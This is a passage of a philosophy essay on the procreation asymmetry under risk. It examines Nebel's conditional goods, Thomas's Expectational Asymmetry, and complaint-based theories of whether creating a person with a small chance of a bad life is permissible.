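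Nebel's explanation of this difference between good and bad lives starts with conditional desires. Suppose you don't want to die next week, but if you do, you want your children to inherit your house. If you die and they inherit it, the desire is satisfied. If you die and they don't, it is frustrated. If you live, it lapses. (Nebel's word is "cancelled", which is unrelated to McMahan's cancelling.) If you are rational, you will prefer both satisfaction and lapse to frustration, other things being equal. But the desire gives you no reason to prefer satisfaction to lapse. If it did, you would have a reason to welcome dying so that your children could have the house.

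Some goods may have the same structure. Nebel calls something a conditional good for a person if we ought to want it for that person's sake only on some condition. Its frustration is worse for the person than its lapse, but its satisfaction need not be better than its lapse. Because it is permissible to prefer either satisfaction or lapse, he considers them incommensurable. He suggests that everything good for a person is conditional on something that requires the person to exist. Pleasure, for example, might be good for a thing only if it is or has been conscious, which would explain why we don't regret, for a rock's sake, that it feels no pleasure.

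If this is right, all of a person's goods lapse when the person never exists. A happy life satisfies them, which is no better than their lapsing, and a life of pure misery frustrates them, which is worse. A bad life with some good parts is also worse than non-existence, because we can imagine a life with no good parts and less severe frustrations that is better than this mixed life but still worse than never existing.

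Nebel finds some support in our attitudes to early death. Suppose an asteroid may kill everyone tomorrow. Ziggy is a newly conceived zygote and Addie is twenty, and each would otherwise live happily to eighty. Many people think that death would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose twenty more years. If both would instead be miserable until eighty, death seems better for Ziggy than for Addie, because it would spare Ziggy more suffering. Conditional goods can explain both judgements. If Ziggy dies early, most of Ziggy's goods lapse. This is better than having them frustrated in a long miserable life, but no worse than having them satisfied in a long happy one. Nebel aims to explain how asymmetric comparativism could possibly be true, and doesn't claim that this will persuade anyone who lacks these intuitions.

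This account depends on the difference between frustration and lapse. Bader also makes a person's good conditional on existence, but concludes that neither happy nor miserable lives are comparable with non-existence. He therefore has to base the reason not to create miserable people on something other than such a comparison.

### Three settings and one assumption

Nebel's view appears to have antinatalist implications in three settings he describes. First, suppose we could create many happy people and one person whose life would fall just short of being worth living. This would be worse for that person and better for nobody. Second, suppose we could create one person whose life would almost certainly be wonderful but might not be worth living. This is the standard case without the numbers. Creating the person might be worse for them and certainly would not be better for them. Third, suppose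 a life is certain to be worth living but contains some bad things. Its frustrations make it worse than non-existence in some ways, and its satisfactions don't make it better in any, so even an excellent life with one disappointment might seem worse than never existing.

The third setting is McMahan's problem of the mixed life, which on Nebel's account has the same structure as the problem of the risky life. In each setting, the unwelcome verdict comes from assuming that an option that is worse in one respect and better in none must be worse overall, or wrong. The respects are different people in the first setting, possible states of the world in the second, and aspects of a person's good in the third.

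The assumption resembles a principle that almost everyone accepts, that an option is better overall than another if it is better in some respect and *at least as good* in every other. Nebel says that one option "pseudodominates" another when it is better in some respect and merely *no worse* in every other. These conditions are equivalent if the options can be compared in every respect. But if the value of a good life is incommensurable with that of non-existence, a good life is no worse than non-existence without being at least as good.

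Nebel shows that we can't always treat pseudodominance as decisive. Take three options, A, B and C, and three respects, *i*, *j* and *k*. The value *x*⁺ is better than *x*, and *y* is incommensurable with both.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect *i* | *x* | *x*⁺ | *y* |
| Respect *j* | *x*⁺ | *y* | *x* |
| Respect *k* | *y* | *x* | *x*⁺ |

B is better than A in respect *i*, because *x*⁺ is better than *x*. In respects *j* and *k*, one option has *y* and the other has *x* or *x*⁺, so neither is better. B therefore pseudodominates A. C pseudodominates B, because it is better in respect *k* and incommensurable in *i* and *j*. But A pseudodominates C, because it is better in respect *j* and incommensurable in *i* and *k*. If pseudodominance made the pseudodominated option worse, A would be worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If it made that option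 wrong, no option would be permissible.

We can apply the table to risky creation. Let *x* be a life at +50, *x*⁺ a life at +60 and *y* non-existence, and let the three respects be equally likely results of spinning a wheel. Under each option, a possible person has a one-third chance each of a life at +50, a life at +60 and never existing. The options differ only in which result leads to which outcome. It would be absurd to call one option worse than another, let alone to call all three wrong.

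A few philosophers accept that "better than" can be cyclic, and Nebel answers them elsewhere. One could also keep part of the assumption by giving up the claim that pseudodominance makes an option worse and retaining only a rule for two-option choices: we ought not to choose an option if the alternative pseudodominates it. This rule covers the standard case, where the only options are creating the being and creating no one, so no cycle can arise. Across three separate choices, though, the rule would require us to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Someone who shares Thomas's tolerance for intransitive verdicts might accept this.

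In the wheel case, A and B offer the person exactly the same chances of the same lives, yet the two-option rule would still require us to choose B. If options with identical prospects should receive the same verdict, that rule is false as well. An objector could narrow the rule further, so that it applies only when one of the options is certain to create no one. The wheel case does not refute this narrower rule, but the rule needs separate support because it can't rely on a general principle about options that are worse in one respect and better in none.

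### What Nebel's reply leaves undecided

Nebel's argument therefore shows that an inference the objection relies on is invalid. Even if creating the being in the standard case might be worse for it and could not be better, as asymmetric comparativism implies, it doesn't follow from this alone that the creation is wrong. In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper similarly accepts Benatar's asymmetry between the absence of pain and the absence of pleasure but denies that it makes never existing better.

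But one of Nebel's own examples of a conditional good suggests that pseudodominated options may still be bad choices. He borrows from Derek Parfit a free drug whose only effect is to make you want more of it. Satisfying that desire is arguably no better for you than never having had it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the supply will run out after your first dose. Taking the drug would be foolish, because you would risk frustration for something no better than what you already have. If the goods of a life are conditional in the same way, Nebel needs to explain why a creator should risk a bad life when nobody should risk taking the drug. He can't easily answer that a wonderful life is far better than a satisfied craving, because on his view neither is better than the alternative in which the person or the craving never exists.

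The view also doesn't determine which risks are too great. Compare the standard case with one that has a 1% chance of a life at +1 and a 99% chance of a life at −1. Creating no one pseudodominates creating the being in both cases. If pseudodominance is decisive, creating the being is wrong in both. If it isn't, asymmetric comparativism doesn't explain why creating the being is permissible in the first case but not in the second.

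Nebel grants that he has not identified a complete theory that includes asymmetric comparativism and avoids the antinatalist implications. He mentions several candidates, including Wlodek Rabinowicz's form of utilitarianism, which has a neutral range of welfare levels. For this purpose, the range would contain every level from zero upwards. Expected welfare would distinguish the two gambles, since it is 98.99 for the first and −0.98 for the second. But anyone who uses these figures must still explain why an expected welfare of 98.99 is no reason to create anyone.

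## Judging creation by expected welfare

Thomas proposes a principle, the Expectational Asymmetry, that uses expected welfare to show that creating the being is permissible, without implying that anyone ought to create it. The principle applies when the only options are to create no one or to create some additional people, and the choice affects nobody else. Under this principle, we ought not to create people whose lives would all be bad in expectation. If their lives would all be good in expectation, we may create them, but we don't have to.

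A life is good in expectation if its expected welfare is above zero, and bad in expectation if it is below zero. When a life's quality is certain, its expected welfare is just its welfare, so the principle agrees with the original asymmetry. Creating a life certain to be at −1 is wrong, and creating a life certain to be at +100 is optional. In the standard case the expected welfare is 98.99, so creating the being is optional too. On this reply, premise 1 is false. The 1% chance of a bad life counts against creation only by lowering the expected welfare from 100 to 98.99.

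The principle also removes an oddity of the expected-harm rule, which allowed a creator to create a life certain to be at +1 but not to choose the far better lottery. Each is now permissible when the only alternative is to create no one. When all three options are available, Thomas's wider theory permits the lottery and creating no one, but rules out the certain life at +1 because the same being could have had much better prospects. Thomas reaches a parallel verdict when the options are to create no one, give Eve a good life, or give her a life 10 units better.

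He doesn't claim to have found exactly the right principle. He says that it is "in the right ballpark" and leaves room for variations.

### How much risk the principle permits

Let the good outcome be a life at *G*, let the bad outcome be a life at −*B*, and let *p* be the probability of the bad one. The expected welfare is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pB*. This is zero or more when *G* is at least *p*(*G* + *B*), which means that creation is permissible when

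*p* ≤ *G*/(*G* + *B*).

(If the two sides are equal, the expected welfare is exactly zero and neither half of the principle applies. It seems natural to treat such a prospect like a neutral life and permit it.)

With *G* = 100 and *B* = 1, the limit is 100/101, or about 99%. The 1% risk in the standard case is far below it. With *G* = 100 and *B* = 10,000, the limit is 100/10,100, or about 0.99%. A 1% risk of such a terrible life is therefore slightly too high, while a 0.99% risk is just acceptable, with an expected welfare of +0.01. Any rule that weighs good outcomes against bad ones will have a sharp boundary like this.

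The first of these limits is harder to accept than the second. Reverse the odds in the standard case, so that there is a 99% chance of a life at −1 and a 1% chance of a life at +100. The expected welfare is

0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01,

so the Expectational Asymmetry permits creating the being. In the ordinary sense of "expect", the creator expects it to have a bad life, and will nearly always be right. One could reply that a life at −1 is hardly a tragedy. But the limit depends only on the ratio of *G* to *B*, so we can multiply both by 100 without changing it. A creator may then bring about a being with a 99% chance of a life at −100, as far below neutral as the good life in the standard case is above it, for the sake of a 1% chance of a life at +10,000.

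If there is no upper limit to how good a life can be, then for any bad life and any probability of it short of certainty, the expected-welfare rule permits the gamble when the possible good life is good enough. The expected-harm rule went wrong by ignoring the size of the good outcome, but the expected-welfare rule gives it unlimited influence. This problem isn't specific to the asymmetry. Utilitarians who maximise expected total welfare must say that creating the being with the reversed odds is *required* when nobody else is affected, which is surely worse than saying that it is allowed.

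### Counting the bad outcome double

One response is to give bad outcomes more weight than they get in expected welfare. Thomas mentions that moral requirements might be risk-averse about a person's welfare, though he mostly sets this aside. The simplest such rule counts the bad outcome double. Creation is then permissible when (1 − *p*)*G* is at least 2*pB*, and the limit on *p* becomes *G*/(*G* + 2*B*).

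| Good life | Bad life | Highest permitted chance of the bad life | The same, counting the bad life double |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −1 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| +100 | −100 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| +100 | −10,000 | 0.99% | 0.50% |

The standard case passes, with a weighted total of 99 − 0.02 = 98.98. The case with reversed odds now fails, at 1 − 1.98 = −0.98. Doubling also changes the verdict on a 1% chance of a life at −5,000. Many people would refuse to take that risk even though the expected welfare is +49, and the cautious rule now rejects it too, because the weighted total is 99 − 100 = −1. Verdicts about lives whose welfare is certain stay the same, because doubling a number doesn't change whether it is above or below zero.

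But doubling the weight of bad lives rules out only a few of the awkward cases. A being with a 98% chance of a life at −1 and a 2% chance of a life at +100 still passes, at 2 − 1.96 = 0.04. To forbid creating such beings whenever a bad life is more likely than a good one, we would have to count the bad life a hundred times. The standard case would still pass, at 99 − 1 = 98, but it would fail if the 1% chance were of a life at −100, since 99 − 100 is below zero. So if as many as one child in a hundred had a life as bad as the other children's lives were good, this rule would condemn having children, considering only the children's welfare, and we would be close to antinatalism again.

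A creator could instead follow two rules, one about expected welfare and another that forbids creating a being whose life will probably be bad. The second rule would deal with the reversed odds directly, but it would also forbid a gamble with a 51% chance of −1 and a 49% chance of +100. The expected welfare of that gamble is 48.49, and it's not obvious that taking it is wrong.

The asymmetry doesn't determine how cautious to be, because all these rules are consistent with it about lives whose quality is certain. But a cautious rule conflicts with the Expectational Asymmetry as stated, because it makes some lives that are good in expectation wrong to create. Thomas makes this point about a variant that gives the value of possible good lives only half weight, which here is equivalent to counting bad lives double.

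### Measuring harm before the outcome is known

The Expectational Asymmetry applies only when one of the options is to create no one. Often, we must instead choose between two acts that might each lead to someone's existence. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019), in *Population Ethics under Risk*, observe that population ethics has largely ignored uncertainty, although most public policy choices involve it. Defenders of the Harm Minimization View are a partial exception. If they could find the right measure of harm under risk, they might have a rule for all these choices, with the Expectational Asymmetry as a special case.

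McDermott suggested comparing what a person gets in each outcome with what she could have expected under the alternative. This changes the results when a person will exist either way. Suppose Eve can have 10 units for certain, or either 0 or 20 on the toss of a coin. Measured outcome by outcome, the expected harm is 5 units for both options. On McDermott's measure, the certain option involves no harm, because the gamble also offers 10 on average, while the gamble still involves an expected harm of 5. The measure therefore favours the certain option. But it still forbids creating Eve in her original coin toss (Case 4). Thomas thinks the same case refutes a later proposal by Daniel Cohen.

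Meacham's approach is more promising. *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* sets out his form of the Harm Minimization View for an agent who knows what each option will lead to. Thomas attributes to him a version for risky choices, on which an act harms someone by how much more expected welfare she would have had under the alternative best for her. On this version, creating the being in the standard case does it no harm, because its expected welfare is 98.99 if it is created and zero if it is not.

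The trouble comes from counting non-existence as zero welfare. Thomas's Case 5 has three acts. In the last, Eve's existence depends on whether a coin lands on its edge, which I will assume has a probability of 1%.

| | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | Exists for certain, at 10 |
| Act 2 | 10 | Never exists |
| Act 3 | 15 | 1% chance of existing, at 15 |

Acts 1 and 2 differ only in whether Eve exists with a good life, so the asymmetry permits either. But Eve's expected welfare is 10 under Act 1 and zero under Act 2, so Act 2 seems to harm her by 10 units, and we would have to create her. That would return us to the utilitarian view that the asymmetry was meant to replace.

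An obvious repair is to ignore anyone who is certain never to exist under the act in question. Act 2 then harms nobody, but the exemption doesn't cover Eve under Act 3, which gives her a 1% chance of existing. Her expected welfare under Act 3 is 0.15, which is 9.85 less than under Act 1. Adam gains only 5 units from Act 3, so the view implies that we should choose Act 1. Thomas finds it hard to believe that Act 2 could be a permissible alternative to Act 1 when Act 3 is not. Act 3 differs from Act 2 only in making Adam better off and adding a small chance of an even better life for Eve. On these numbers, her supposed harm exceeds Adam's gain until her chance of existing reaches one third.

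Eve's expected welfare conditional on existing is 10 under Act 1 and 15 under Act 3, so judging the acts by this measure gives the sensible result that Act 3 doesn't harm her. But the measure fails in Case 6, where one act makes it certain that Eve will exist at −10, and the other creates her only if the coin lands on its edge, at −11. Conditional on existing, she does slightly better under the first act, so a rule that minimised harm in this sense would guarantee her a bad life to avoid a tiny chance of a marginally worse one. Her unconditional expected welfare correctly favours the second act, since it is −10 under the first and, if the chance of the edge is 1%, −0.11 under the second.

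None of this affects the verdict on the standard case. If *q* is the probability that an act leads to someone's existence, her unconditional expected welfare is *q* multiplied by her expected welfare conditional on existing. Since *q* is positive, the two figures always have the same sign, and the Expectational Asymmetry depends only on the sign when the alternative is to create no one. For example, if an attempt to create the being in the standard case has an even chance of working, the conditional figure is still 98.99 and the unconditional one is 49.495, so the attempt is permissible on either measure. The two measures can give different verdicts only when we compare two acts that might each create someone, because *q* can then differ between them.

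Thomas's own solution classifies people separately for each way the coin might land. A person is *necessary* in an outcome of the coin toss if she would exist there under both acts, and *contingent* if she would exist there under only one. The case for one act over another starts with the expected difference in welfare for necessary people, plus the expected difference for contingent people with bad lives. Thomas then considers contingent people with good lives. In the version he finds most natural, their expected welfare can weaken or cancel an opposing case, but it can't reverse that case or strengthen one it supports.

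In Case 5, Adam's 5 units and Eve's 1% chance of 5 extra units make a case of 5.05 for Act 3 over Act 1. Act 1 has a 99% chance of creating Eve, at 10, when Act 3 would not, which is worth 9.9 units. This is enough to offset the case for Act 3, so either act is permissible. In Case 6 there are no good lives to offset anything, and the case for the act that probably creates no one is 9.9 − 0.01 = 9.89. For a single risky creation, when the alternative is to create no one, the strength of the case for creating comes to

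min{0, (1 − *p*)*G* − *pB*},

meaning zero or the expected welfare, whichever is lower. It is negative when *p* is above the limit derived earlier, and it is never positive, so nothing of this kind could require anyone to create the being.

### Why good outcomes should count at all

The formula gives the verdicts that most people want, but a critic could suspect that it was built to do so. Thomas's first argument for the Expectational Asymmetry is that the expected-harm rule leads to an unwelcome antinatalism in Eve's case, while judging by expected welfare does not. Someone who already finds the asymmetry ad hoc, as McMahan does, will ask why the good outcomes belong in the calculation if they give us no reason to create anyone.

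The need to deal with risk doesn't by itself justify using expected welfare. In a talk on the paper, Thomas points out that standard expected utility theory assumes that our rankings of options are transitive, while the asymmetry strongly suggests that "ought to choose" is not. He instead proposes three general principles about risk, and proves that they determine what a theory implies about risky choices, given what it implies about choices with certain outcomes. These principles don't favour expected welfare either. They lead us to judge choices by expected harm if we start from the Harm Minimization View, and by expected total welfare if we start from maximising total welfare. The case for including good outcomes therefore needs a separate argument.

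A better answer separates how valuable an act is from whether we are required to do it. Thomas suggests that an act's value as a means may depend on expected total welfare, although some of the considerations that make an act valuable don't generate requirements. Suppose one act creates Eve at +1 if a coin lands heads, another creates her at +10 if it lands tails, and each otherwise creates no one. Choosing the first act seems gratuitous. But if we knew how the coin would land, either act would be permissible, since one would create Eve at a positive level of welfare and the other would create no one. It would be strange if not knowing made the first act wrong. Thomas leaves this case open, but one possible answer is that the second act is better without being required.

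If that distinction is sound, it explains how the figure of 98.99 can make creation permissible without making it obligatory. On the version of the theory described above, maximising expected total welfare in a choice between two acts is always allowed but not always required. Many people think the same of large sacrifices for strangers. However, only those who think that a good life makes an act more valuable can use this explanation. Earl can accept that claim, because on his reading the asymmetry denies only that good lives supply requiring reasons. Bader denies that they supply any pro tanto reason, so he would need a different account of why the 99% chance should count.

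Another danger is that if good lives can justify creation, they could also end up requiring it. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell 2026) examines one way this could happen. Georgia exists whatever we do. We can leave her at a welfare level of 100 and create no one, leave her at 100 and create Irving at 1,000, or raise her to 101 and create Hank at −1,000. We should not create Hank, but because that option would be better for Georgia, there is a small reason against each of the other two. If Irving's good life can offset the reason against creating him, and nothing offsets the reason against creating no one, it looks as if we must create Irving, even though those two options differ only in that one contains an extra person with a good life.

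Thomas's formula avoids this result because it compares options in pairs. Georgia is at 100 whether or not we create Irving, so there is nothing to offset, and both options are permissible. Another of Campbell's cases is more difficult. Ella exists whatever we do. We can leave her at −9 and create no one, raise her to 1 and create Fred at 1, or lower her to −10 and create Fred at 1,000. Between leaving her at −9 and lowering her to −10, the formula permits either, because Fred's life offsets the unit that Ella loses. But we ought to raise her to 1 rather than leave her at −9, since she gains 10 units. And we ought to lower her to −10 rather than raise her to 1, since Fred gains 999 units and Ella loses only 11. These verdicts take us from −9 to 1 and then to −10, and none requires a move back. When all three options are available, Thomas's rule for combining pairwise verdicts therefore permits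 only lowering Ella to −10.

So we would have to create Fred and make Ella worse off than if we had created no one. Campbell finds requirements of this kind deeply implausible. He proves that every theory on which harmless acts are always permissible implies either such a requirement or at least one of three other unwelcome results. The first is that we may create only bad lives when we could have created only good ones. The second is that we may let any number of extra people suffer any amount of extra harm, and the third is that in some situations every option is wrong. Campbell counts the theories Thomas published in 2022 among those his proof covers. The problem can't arise in the standard case, which has just two options, but it means that the verdict "permitted but not required" is secure only in two-option choices.

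Comparisons with other subjects may help us decide whether a good outcome can offset a risk even if it gives us no reason to take that risk. Li, in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, finds the same pattern in our reasons for acquiring beliefs. Jane can buy a book about how much a cloud weighs. The subject does not interest her, and she knows that she will believe whatever she reads in it. Learning that the book is wrong would give her an epistemic reason not to buy it, but learning that it is right would not by itself give her a reason to buy it. Li's example involves no risk, but we can add some by supposing that the book has a 99% chance of being right. It would be odd to tell Jane that she ought not to read it because she might acquire a false belief about clouds, since by that standard nearly all idle reading would be an epistemic mistake.

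This case favours the expected-welfare reply. The free drug in Nebel's discussion counted against it, because a 1% chance of an unsatisfied craving seemed a good enough reason not to start taking the drug. The difference may be that a satisfied craving is worth nothing, while a true belief is worth something even if we have no reason to seek it. If so, a good life is more like the true belief. A critic could say that a true belief about clouds does give Jane a very slight reason to read the book, and that this is why the risk seems acceptable.

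Li's explanation of the pattern raises a further difficulty. Li illustrates the explanation with a view on which a good life makes things better only if the person actually comes to exist. Citing this improvement as a reason to create the person would mean relying on a reason that exists only because of the act it is supposed to support, which Li compares to laundering money. Reasons *against* an act are not suspicious in this way, even when they exist only if one performs it. A creator who defends a risky creation by pointing to the good life that will probably result may seem to be laundering reasons too.

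However, Li's principle concerns whether things would be better or worse overall if one acted. It judges a life with 110 units of joy and 10 of pain to be good overall, and so finds no reason against creating it, rather than counting the pain against creation and discarding the joy as self-justifying. The Expectational Asymmetry likewise adds up the possible outcomes of a lottery before asking whether there is a reason against the act. In its favour, the lottery is what the creator chooses. But the joy and pain in Li's case belong to a single life that someone will have, whereas the lottery's outcomes are different possible lives, of which the being will have only one. In the standard case, Li's principle gives no reason against creating the being if we apply it to the whole prospect, but a slight reason against and none in favour if we apply it to each life the being might have.

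## The person who gets the bad life, in one case and in many

Suppose a creator creates the being in the standard case because its expected welfare is high, and the 1% chance of a bad life comes up. The being can object that its life is bad for it and that the creator could have prevented this by doing nothing. The creator can point to the expected welfare of 98.99, but the being has had none of the welfare that made the figure so high, and nobody would have missed out on that welfare if the creator had done nothing.

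This challenge to judging creation ex ante is especially awkward for people who accept the asymmetry, because many of them explain it by appealing to objections of this kind.

### How complaints explain the asymmetry

A complaint is an objection that someone could raise, on their own behalf, to an act that affected them. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that the asymmetry follows if our basic moral aim is to avoid giving people reasonable complaints. Aaron (2023) explains why in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*. If we create someone with a bad life, that person has a complaint, but if we decline to create someone who would have had a good life, no one exists to complain. Abelard Podgorski's phrase for this is "no ghostly complaints". People with good lives may be grateful for them, but on this view we have no moral reason to produce gratitude.

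Campbell groups several such views together as harm-avoidance theories. On these theories, an option can result in two kinds of harm. A person suffers comparative harm if she would exist under either option and is worse off under this one, and existential harm if her life is bad and she would not have existed under the other. The theories all claim that an option is permissible if nobody suffers either harm under it, provided that nothing matters except how many people exist, who they are and how well off they are. Campbell also sets aside choices between creating different people. In the standard case, the claim implies that creating no one is permissible, since it harms no one. It doesn't settle whether the creator may create the being, because that might result in existential harm and the claim doesn't cover chances of harm.

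### Complaints about prospects and complaints about outcomes

To apply a complaint-based theory to the standard case, we have to decide whether the being's complaint depends on its prospects or its outcome.

If the complaint depends on prospects, the being has no complaint even if its life turns out to be bad, and creating it is permissible. If the complaint depends on the outcome, the being has a complaint of one unit if the 1% chance of a bad life is realized. If a creator deciding beforehand multiplies this possible complaint by its probability, creating the being is wrong, as it is under the expected-harm rule.

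One could also ignore the probability and say that the creator acted wrongly if the life turns out badly and permissibly if it turns out well. But then two creators could make the same decision on the same evidence and only one would have acted wrongly. Neither could have used the theory to decide what to do.

The outcome reading fits the explanation of the asymmetry better, because that explanation depends on who exists and what they can say on their own behalf, and the person who exists after an unlucky creation has a bad life, not a 1% chance of one. But the prospects reading fits the way we judge many risks to people who already exist. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) imagines that your own child will have a lifetime welfare of zero if you do nothing. You could do something that would very probably make the child's life much better, but with a small chance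 of leaving their lifetime welfare far below zero. Roberts thinks taking the gamble is plausibly permissible, even if it turns out badly, and that we can say the same about creating people with good prospects.

If nobody gambles, your child still exists and is stuck at zero, so it has something to lose from your caution, whereas the being in the standard case never exists. This difference matters on Roberts's own theory, which holds that a person's loss counts morally only in worlds where that person exists. Someone who never exists may have missed a wonderful life, but that loss doesn't count against the world in which they missed it.

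Roberts still has an answer to the unlucky being. She believes a good life is better for a person than never existing, so she can say the gamble was worth taking from the being's own point of view. Bader can't say this, because he denies that existence can be better or worse for anyone than non-existence.

A defender of the outcome reading might press the point about caution further by comparing a creator with a surgeon. A surgeon who refuses to perform a promising but risky operation may give the patient a complaint, which helps to explain why the surgeon may take the risk. A creator who refuses to take a risk gives nobody a complaint, so no opposing complaint weighs against that of the unlucky being. However, we don't usually need an opposing complaint to justify taking a risk. Suppose someone takes a neighbour's child to the zoo, when the child would have had a pleasant enough day at home.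 Nobody could have complained if the trip had never been offered. If it rains and the child has a slightly miserable afternoon, the child still has no serious complaint, because the trip was a good idea. This was partly because the trip was likely to be better for the child than staying at home, so someone who agrees with Bader can't simply apply the same verdict to creation. But the example shows that good prospects can remove a complaint even if declining the risk would have wronged nobody.

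### What recent theories say about risk

Most complaint-based theories are stated for agents who know what their acts will lead to, but Pummer's also covers agents who don't. On his view, what someone could say against an act from their own point of view can give us a reason that requires us not to perform it, while what they could say in its favour can give us a reason that permits the act but doesn't require it. He applies this to Amy, who would have a 99% chance of 60 years of happiness with no suffering, and a 1% chance of six months of suffering with no happiness. He thinks the small risk of suffering gives us a weak requiring reason against creating Amy, and the large chance of happiness gives us a permitting reason strong enough to defeat it. Weighted by probability, the happiness comes to 59.4 years and the suffering to less than two days.

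This gives the ordinary verdict, but the permitting reason depends on what Amy could say in favour of the act. If she gets only the six months of suffering, she can say nothing in its favour. Pummer's reply therefore works only if we consider what someone could say on Amy's behalf before anyone knows how her life will go, or if the gratitude of a lucky Amy is an adequate reply to the complaint of an unlucky one. He follows Thomas on this case and then sets uncertainty aside.

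On Michael McDermott's 2019 theory and Joe Horton's 2021 theory, an option is permissible if and only if nobody can reasonably object to it. Campbell states both theories without probabilities. For McDermott, a person can reasonably object if some alternative would have been better for her and involved less total harm. Horton requires, among other things, that the alternative be better for her and give greater total welfare to the people who exist under the option she objects to. Both count non-existence as zero for this purpose. If we enter −1 as the being's welfare, it can object on either theory, because creating no one would have been better for it, with no harm and a total welfare of zero. If we enter 98.99, it can't object on either. Neither theory specifies which number to use.

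Aaron replaces complaints with the idea that we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them. Goods can still justify bads. He compares a good to a lamppost, which can keep a dog from running away without pulling in the opposite direction. McMahan found it ad hoc to claim that goods give us no reasons in procreation but do elsewhere. Aaron avoids this charge by holding that goods never give us reasons, even when we are dealing with people who already exist.

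This still doesn't tell us whether the joys of a life at +100 can justify the bads of a life at −1 when only one of those lives will occur. Aaron uses probabilities for a different purpose, to assess how great a misfortune unfulfilled potential is. He thinks failing to reach a level of welfare is a greater misfortune the more likely members of one's kind were to reach it. Suppose that beings of a certain kind all face the lottery in the standard case. Since 99% of them reach +100, one that ends up at −1 suffers a large misfortune, and a safer lottery would make that misfortune worse as well as rarer. On this view, the bad outcome in the standard case is worse than the figure of −1 suggests.

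Other explanations of the asymmetry make an act's permissibility depend on whether the agent performs it. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) discuss and reject one of these, moral actualism, in *The Parent Trap*. It holds that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative would have been better for the people who actually exist. If someone creates a being and its life goes well, the act was permissible. If its life goes badly, the act was wrong, because there is now an actual person for whom the outcome is worse than non-existence. The creator therefore can't find out in advance whether the act will be permissible. Judging the act by expected welfare instead of its outcome would fix this, but it would also imply that the unlucky being has no complaint.

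Campbell and Kaczmarek's own objection isn't about risk. Their character Wilma can stay childless, have a miserable child and be somewhat happier herself, or pay heavily for a cure and have a happy child. The theories they criticise imply that Wilma acts wrongly unless she pays for the cure and has the child, although this would leave her worse off than staying childless. Thornley (2023), in *The procreation asymmetry, improvable-life avoidance and impairable-life acceptance*, raises two problems for Horton's and Podgorski's theories, one of which is an acute version of the fault that Ross's example exposed in the Harm Minimization View. Much of the recent debate is about how a theory should handle cases with three options rather than the standard two.

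### A thousand risky lives

Now suppose that a creator makes 1,000 beings, each with the prospects of the standard case and each independent of the others. The expected number of bad lives is 10. The probability that every life is good is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so the probability of at least one bad life is about 99.996%. Even with only 69 beings, at least one bad life is more likely than not.

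If complaints depend on prospects, creating many beings instead of one changes nothing, because each still has an expected welfare of 98.99. If complaints depend on outcomes, the expected harm rises from 0.01 to 10, but creating even one such being was already wrong. So the near-certainty that someone will have a bad life matters only to a person who would accept a small risk to one being but would not knowingly bring about a bad life.

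If a single creation is permissible, it seems that 1,000 creators who make one being each do nothing wrong, yet the beings have the same prospects as they would if one creator made them all. It is hard to see why the number of creators should matter to any of the beings. Each being complains on its own behalf, so one whose life is at −1 has the same complaint whether or not the other 999 exist. Creating many beings makes it nearly certain that somebody will have that complaint, but it doesn't make the complaint any stronger. A creator who plans 1,000 lives may have a greater duty to look for ways to reduce the risk, since it affects more beings, but that is different from a duty to create no one.

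We can also make a bad life unlikely again without improving anyone's prospects. Suppose that a single draw decides how all 1,000 beings fare, with a 99% chance that they all have good lives and a 1% chance that they all have bad ones. The probability that somebody has a bad life falls from 99.996% to 1%, but the expected number of bad lives is still 10 and each being's prospects are unchanged. Someone who objected to the independent lotteries because a bad life was almost certain would have to welcome this change. But it would be strange to think that a creator acts any better by arranging for the bad lives to come all at once or not at all.

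### From one risky life to a mixed population

In these examples, the creator knows roughly how many bad lives there will be but not who will have them. Thomas argues that it wouldn't matter if the creator did know. In his Case 10, we can create no one, or create Eve and Cain at 10 and Abel at −1. The outcomes are certain, and Abel's life would be slightly bad. In Case 11, we can create no one, or create Ann, Bea and Cat, whose lives depend on chance. Thomas uses a coin toss, but the argument is exact only if the three results are equally likely, so we can use a three-sided die instead.

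| | Die lands on 1 | Die lands on 2 | Die lands on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Thomas uses three principles to connect these cases to a gamble with a single life.

- **Statewise Supervenience** compares two choices one result at a time. If the same number of people fare in the same ways under each option, whatever the result, the choices must get the same verdict. It doesn't matter which people they are. However the die lands in Case 11, two people are at 10 and one is at −1, as in Case 10. The two cases must therefore get the same verdict.
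- **Personwise Supervenience** compares two choices one person at a time. If each person has the same chances of faring in each way under the options, the choices must get the same verdict. Ann, Bea and Cat each have a two-thirds chance of a life at 10 and a one-third chance of a life at −1. They would have the same chances if their fates were tied together, so that all three were at 10 if the die landed on 1 or 2 and all three were at −1 if it landed on 3. So Case 11 must get the same verdict as this tied version.
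- **Scale Invariance** says that multiplying the number of people doesn't matter. Three people who share a single fate are like one person copied three times, so we can replace them with one person who has a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of −1.

We must therefore judge creating Eve, Cain and Abel in the same way as creating one person with those chances. That person's expected welfare is 19/3, or about 6.33, which is also the average welfare in Case 10.

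Thomas says that Cases 10 and 11 must be decided in parallel with Eve's original coin toss. Strictly, they share only its general form, because in the coin toss a good life is at +100 and the bad result is very unlikely. An exact match requires the proportions in the group to equal the probabilities in the gamble, and the welfare levels to be the same. The group that matches the standard case has 100 people, 99 at +100 and one at −1, with an average welfare of 98.99.

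The same reasoning turns the Expectational Asymmetry into what Thomas calls the Group-Level Asymmetry. We ought not to create a group of people whose lives would be bad on average, and we may but don't have to create a group whose lives would be good on average. So anyone who accepts the expected-welfare reply must either reject at least one of the three principles or accept that we may create 99 people with wonderful lives together with one person who is certain to have a bad life.

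This makes the complaint harder to answer, because Abel was going to be at −1 from the start, so nobody can tell him that his prospects were good.

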